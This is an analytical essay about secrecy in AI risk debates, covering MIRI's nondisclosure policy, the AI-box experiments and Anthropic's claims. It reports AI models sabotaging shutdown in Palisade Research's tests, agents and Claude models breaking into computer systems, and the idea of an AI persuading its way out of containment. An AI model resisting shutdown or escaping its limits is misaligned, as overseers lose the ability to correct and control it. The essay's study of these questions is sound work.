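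MIRI had already reversed itself once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the organisation in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI, he later decided that this was completely wrong. Around 2003, the organisation turned to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

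### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in MIRI's *2018 update* that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences.

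MIRI adopted the policy partly because its research might speed up dangerous AI. It explained this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower limit for each result, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory helped researchers invent modern machine learning. If MIRI's ideas resembled interval arithmetic, every AI developer ought to have them, but if they were more like probability theory, publishing them might help developers build powerful systems before anyone knew how to control them. MIRI thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind it had, so it favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

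MIRI also meant the policy to help its researchers think. Some had begun to avoid whole areas of thought, because any idea there might be dangerous and checking took a lot of effort. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI did not want them to have "walls within their own heads", so it let them put off asking whether an idea was dangerous until someone proposed to share it widely.

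Soares also thought that explaining unfinished ideas would waste time. He compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed their contents into a few equations.

These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. Researchers can think freely if they know outsiders will not see their ideas for a while, even if MIRI publishes them later. The effort of writing papers explains a lack of papers, but not a refusal to answer a short question. Only the fear of speeding up AI could justify secrecy for many years, and outsiders can hardly check whether that fear is justified, because the danger depends on what somebody might one day build. By contrast, a company that withholds instructions for a cyberattack can at least name the kind of attack it fears.

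The policy had exceptions. MIRI continued to publish some of its theoretical work, and it agreed that one researcher, Evan Hubinger, could make his work public by default. Kmett, a programmer who helped with some of MIRI's projects, wrote that part of his work was unsuited to secrecy because it needed a lot of outside feedback. But MIRI warned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole, so nobody could use it to judge the unpublished research.

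### What donors could judge

Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder for donors to know whether MIRI's work deserved support. When MIRI asked the public for $1 million a year later, it referred donors to the 2018 update for an explanation of why most of its work was not public. In 2020, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave about $4.4 million of the roughly $6.4 million MIRI received. A donor of that size can ask for a private briefing, but someone who gives $100 has to rely on MIRI's reputation or the judgment of larger donors.

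Some critics suspected that talk of dangerous knowledge was an excuse for publishing little, an accusation MIRI had faced under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. The suspicion is hard to dispel because, as in Dye's model of disclosure, a group with no discovery can give the same explanation as one with a dangerous discovery. Other critics argued that secrecy would slow MIRI's allies, who might have built on its ideas, more than it would slow large companies and governments.

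A defender of the policy replied that donors can judge an organisation by its public output, whether or not it has other output. This is sensible advice, and a donor who follows it counts the secret research as worth nothing and gives only if the public work justifies the money. But the defender also concedes the critics' main point, since an organisation that spends most of its effort in secret will then look like a poor use of money even if the secret work is excellent.

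The argument resumed in the winter of 2025–26, when MIRI was raising money again. A commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years, and suggested that for dangerous projects MIRI could give just the type of project and the hours spent. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who was mostly giving his own opinion, answered that MIRI did not publish complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI. He accepted that donors who wanted a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

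That answer is candid and confirms that the case for hiding dangerous ideas does not extend to budgets. Sabien also wrote that MIRI's estimates of its projects' chances of success seem to be "pretty calibrated". Outsiders can't check this without seeing the estimates. MIRI could publish a list of past projects, identified only by number, with the chance it gave each one at the start and whether it succeeded. The list would reveal no methods, and if MIRI had given ten projects a 20% chance each and about two had succeeded, donors would have some reason to trust its next estimate.

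### How the secrecy worked inside MIRI

Jessica Taylor, who did research at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalls in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that many colleagues were working on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a secret project existed. They were supposed to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor left in 2017, so these restrictions began well before MIRI publicly announced its policy.

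Taylor says that nobody pressured her to sign an NDA, although MIRI had pressed people to sign one years earlier during a legal dispute. She also says that executives socially discouraged her from revealing things that would harm MIRI's "brand". If so, outsiders could not have learned about this discouragement by asking what she had signed.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that she had misconstrued some conversations. His detailed example was about a possible plan for using advanced AI, not the secrecy rules. He was wary of replying because people may hesitate to criticise a former employer that answers back. Much of Taylor's post is about mental health problems in the community around MIRI. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputed her explanation of those problems, but that dispute is separate from her claims about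 secrecy.

In the discussion that followed, critics said the rule against asking protected very little, because a researcher could have said "I'm on a secret project" without giving away any ideas. Others pointed out that people doing classified government work follow stricter rules. Such rules are therefore not bizarre, but classified projects usually also have inspectors with the right to see the work, and MIRI's accounts of its policy mention no one in that role. The rule also limits what outsiders can infer from former staff. If researchers did not know about one another's projects, few could have warned that a project was going badly.

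Taylor gives one example of secrecy that readers can now partly assess. She says people discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing the subject would make it arrive sooner. MIRI later polled most of its researchers and published such an estimate in its January 2024 strategy update, with a median of nine years. The change suggests that people there had treated some fairly harmless information as dangerous, even though MIRI could reply that ChatGPT had already started the discussion.

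### What became of the secret research

Two years after announcing the policy, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had looked for a new foundation for AI that would not depend on *gradient descent*, the method of repeated small adjustments that companies use to train their models. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. He and Yudkowsky had also lost hope because progress was too slow. Sabien later said that what he called the research push of 2020 and 2021 was absolutely the right bet but resulted in "(essentially) nothing".

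In 2018, MIRI predicted that secrecy would, on balance, significantly speed up its research. The slow progress does not refute this, since the work might have gone more slowly in public, and nobody tried the same project openly for comparison. But it leaves the prediction without visible support. MIRI deserves credit for being the one to report the failure.

MIRI's original argument now gives less reason to keep the failed research secret. Soares wrote in 2018 that if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, MIRI's ideas would be less likely to influence how companies built it. By 2024 MIRI thought such AI might be only a few years away. MIRI could still object that writing up an abandoned project takes time, or that someone may yet make the idea work. Neither objection would prevent it from letting a few trusted outsiders read the work and report whether it was competent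 and whether it was dangerous.

In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications a higher priority than research. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand how to control it. It says it is alarmed mainly because technical understanding of alignment is far below what the task requires, with little progress so far, "including at MIRI".

The last part of that reason depends on secret work, but it can only be weak evidence. Suppose MIRI's project had a 5% chance of success if alignment is extremely hard and a 20% chance if it is only moderately hard. Failure would then favour the "extremely hard" view by a factor of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, and move a reader from even odds to 54%. Most ambitious projects fail however hard the larger problem is, and outsiders cannot tell whether this one failed for reasons that would defeat other people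 too. Publishing the details could make the failure more informative.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky had used a different kind of secrecy long before 2018. People often told him that a dangerous AI would be harmless if its makers kept it in a "box", a sealed computer that could communicate only by text. He answered that a sufficiently intelligent AI would persuade someone to release it. Some replied that they could not imagine being persuaded, so he offered to play the AI.

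Each game was a private online chat lasting at least two hours. The other player, called the gatekeeper, could refuse for any reason to let Yudkowsky out, but had to keep talking. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay a small sum. On his page about the experiments, Yudkowsky reports that he played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both gatekeepers let him out.

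Neither player in the AI-box experiments was to reveal anything but the result unless both agreed. When someone asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky (2002) answered in the email *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, "Still secret. That's part of the point." He did not want readers to decide that the same words would not have convinced them, and they would find that harder if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper.

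This reasoning has some merit, because people who read an argument calmly, knowing how the conversation ends, may well underestimate its effect on someone in the middle of it. The rule also spared both players embarrassment, so they could play more freely. But readers need to assess whether the argument would work on other people, and Yudkowsky withheld the conversation partly to stop them from doing so. Most companies that withhold a test at least claim that publishing it would help a rival or an attacker.

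Without the transcripts, outsiders cannot rule out less interesting explanations, such as that the gatekeepers agreed to lose so that the public would take AI risk more seriously. The written rules forbade Yudkowsky to use such real-world considerations. He wrote the rules down only after both games, but says he voluntarily followed them in each. A neutral person could have read the conversations and confirmed this without publishing them.

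The page also lists only the first two games. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky disclosed three more that he had never got around to adding. People had offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first of these games, lost the next two and then stopped, because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. Someone reading only the page would think he had won two games out of two, when he had won three out of five.

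Five games are too few to show whether persuasion works only when the gatekeeper has little to lose. If the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random, Yudkowsky would still have won both of the first two games 30% of the time. The gatekeeper who lost a high-stakes game did give the idea some support. He later wrote that he had deliberately tried to be indifferent to the money, and he doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who badly wanted to win.

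The results are reasonable evidence against the narrow claim that no person could ever persuade a determined gatekeeper, since a single honest success refutes it. They are little help in judging how often persuasion would work or whether better precautions would prevent it. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2002 that they were "strictly anecdotal evidence". Sabien was less careful in the recent fundraising discussion, writing that MIRI's response to people who trusted such precautions had been "to demonstrate" that a sophisticated system would have little trouble escaping. This apparently referred to these games, but two or three secret conversations between people cannot show how easily such a system would escape.

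The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about containment, because the public can read long quotations from the agents' messages. The agents got out by breaking into computer systems, not by persuading a gatekeeper, so the attack supports the general worry about containment but not Yudkowsky's claim about persuasion.

### Comparing the two kinds of secrecy

| Question | A company's reassurance about its model | MIRI's warning about advanced AI |
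|---|---|---|
| Does the public claim depend on the hidden evidence? | Usually, because it rests on internal tests | Mostly not, but some supporting claims do |
| Who gains from silence? | The company, and the public where details would help attackers | MIRI, if the work is poor, and the public, if the ideas are dangerous |
| Who bears the harm if the claim is wrong? | Users and the wider public | Donors, and everyone who would have benefited from AI that governments stopped |
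| Can outsiders test it another way? | Partly, if they can use the model | They can examine the argument and experiment on existing models, but cannot test AI that does not exist yet |
| Do contracts bind staff not to criticise? | At some companies, such as Google DeepMind in Britain | Taylor describes social pressure and an old NDA, and current terms are not public |
| Does any law or evaluator reach the files? | Some laws do in part, and evaluators do with the company's consent | No AI safety law does, and MIRI's strategy updates mention no outside reviewer |

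There is a strong case for being as suspicious of MIRI as of AI companies. A rule that secrecy lowers trust is worthless if it applies only to speakers whose conclusions one dislikes. Like a company, MIRI asks for trust and chooses what to disclose. It depends on donations, and its leaders' standing depends on the danger being real. Its reason for secrecy is also harder to check than a company's claim of trade secrecy, because a reader can find out whether competitors publish the same test score but not what an undisclosed idea might lead to in ten years.

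The worldwide halt MIRI wants would also delay whatever medical and economic benefits advanced AI might bring, and some people would die who could otherwise have lived. MIRI says it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. An organisation that wants governments to impose a halt with these consequences should meet at least the standard it expects of a company releasing one product.

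The case on the other side is that MIRI's secret research was an attempt to solve the problem, whereas the argument that the problem exists has been public for many years. Leaving out all of that secret research would make the case for danger almost as strong or as weak as before. By contrast, without the confidential internal data behind Anthropic's statement that the risk from automated research is low, an outsider has little to rely on except METR's word.

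AI companies and MIRI also have different responsibilities. A company that releases a model creates a risk for other people and earns money by doing so, so it seems fair to expect the company to show that the risk is acceptable. MIRI releases no such product. A mistaken warning from MIRI would harm people only if it persuaded governments to act, and they can demand evidence first. If a company's reassurance is mistaken, the harm may begin as soon as people use the model.

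Critics have been able to challenge the argument because it is public. In the same fundraising discussion, one critic cited Clara Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares set out their case. Collier objected that AI had changed completely since 2008, from hand-written programs to systems that learn from human writing, while MIRI's conclusions had stayed the same. Sabien replied that the method of building AI had never been crucial, because any system powerful enough to do what people most want from AI will be very hard to make safe. He added that learned systems are worse because nobody designed their inner workings.

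Another commenter thought that Sabien was defending the claim that powerful AI is hard to make safe, which is weaker than MIRI's claim that it would almost certainly kill everyone. The commenter argued that an AI might harm people without killing them all, strike a deal with them, or have no goals of its own and act as a tool, and that MIRI could not rule out these possibilities without detailed knowledge of how real systems work. Sabien denied that the two claims conflicted, and said that behaviour MIRI had long predicted, such as deception, was now appearing.

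Nobody needed a confidential document to take part in this dispute. That makes MIRI's central argument more open to scrutiny than most reassurances, though no more likely to be right. Many readers cannot judge the argument themselves, so they face Goldman's problem of choosing between experts even when everything is public.

### Warnings that rest on hidden evidence

The defence of MIRI works for its general argument, but not for everything that people in the same circles say. Taylor recalls that at a conference in early 2017 another attendee said a prominent researcher was going around convincing people that human-level AI would arrive in five to 15 years. She says MIRI's leaders were among those who shortened their estimates at about that time. If private conversations of this kind changed their minds, outsiders who later heard several of them give short estimates might have mistaken what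 was partly one person's opinion for independent judgments. By Goldman's reasoning about people who follow others, the extra estimates could have added very little evidence.

When Coxon left Anthropic, he gave a warning about what the people building AI believe. It has a similar weakness, because the public can't hear what his colleagues told him or count how many of them agree. His account may be accurate, but readers have to trust him much as readers of a redacted risk report have to trust the company.

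Warnings about a particular model need evidence about that model, just as reassurances do. If an AI risk organisation said its unpublished tests had found a new model lying in 40% of cases, nobody should believe it more readily than a company that reported 2% from its own unpublished tests. The important difference is therefore between general arguments, which anyone can examine, and claims about particular systems or events, which need data. MIRI's public case consists mostly of general arguments, while most reassurances and some warnings are claims about particular systems or events.

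AI risk organisations can make claims of the second kind openly. Palisade Research tested whether models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would let someone shut them down. According to a newsletter by Clark, Palisade gave each model a series of simple maths problems and warned after the third that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another. Some OpenAI models tried to sabotage the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it. Because the set-up is described and the models are available, other researchers could repeat the test and argue about whether the models had understood the instruction.

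### Anthropic as a company and a source of warnings

The author of that newsletter is the same Jack Clark who commented on MIRI's secrecy in 2018. He has since co-founded Anthropic, which sells some of the most advanced models in the world and also warns about the dangers of such models. Its chief executive, like those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A reader therefore cannot decide once and for all how far to trust Anthropic, because its claims rest on very different evidence:

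| Claim | Kind | What it rests on | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is a risk that deserves global priority | Warning | Public arguments | Judge the arguments without Anthropic's data |
| Some OpenAI models resist shutdown | Warning about a rival's models | Palisade Research's experiments | Read the experiments and try to repeat them |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | Warning, from METR, with which Anthropic broadly agrees | Test scores and internal data, much of it redacted | Check the speed roughly, but hardly the cause |
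| The catastrophic risk from models that automate research is low | Reassurance | Largely internal data | Read METR's review of the private version |
| Claude models broke into real systems during tests | Admission | Anthropic's records | Compare them with other accounts, where these exist |

Warnings about AI can both harm and serve Anthropic's interests. They can frighten customers and invite regulation, which makes them more believable than praise. But a warning that AI is becoming extremely powerful also advertises the product, and it may lead to rules that smaller competitors would find harder to follow. When Clark reports that OpenAI's models resist shutdown, he is relaying another group's findings, but those findings are also bad news about a competitor.

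Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's study closely resembles MIRI's reason for secrecy in 2018. Both feared that publication would help other developers build powerful AI faster. But Anthropic has AI products to protect from competition, which MIRI did not, so outsiders have more reason to ask for an independent check of what Anthropic withholds.

Sometimes one sentence contains both kinds of claim. Suppose Anthropic announced, "Our new model could help criminals attack hospitals, but our safeguards prevent it." Admitting the danger makes the announcement seem honest, so a reader may trust the second half too without noticing. But the two halves need different evidence. Abilities that outside researchers have already found in similar models could support the first. Support for the second depends on how many attacks the safeguards stopped, who designed those attacks and how hard they tried.
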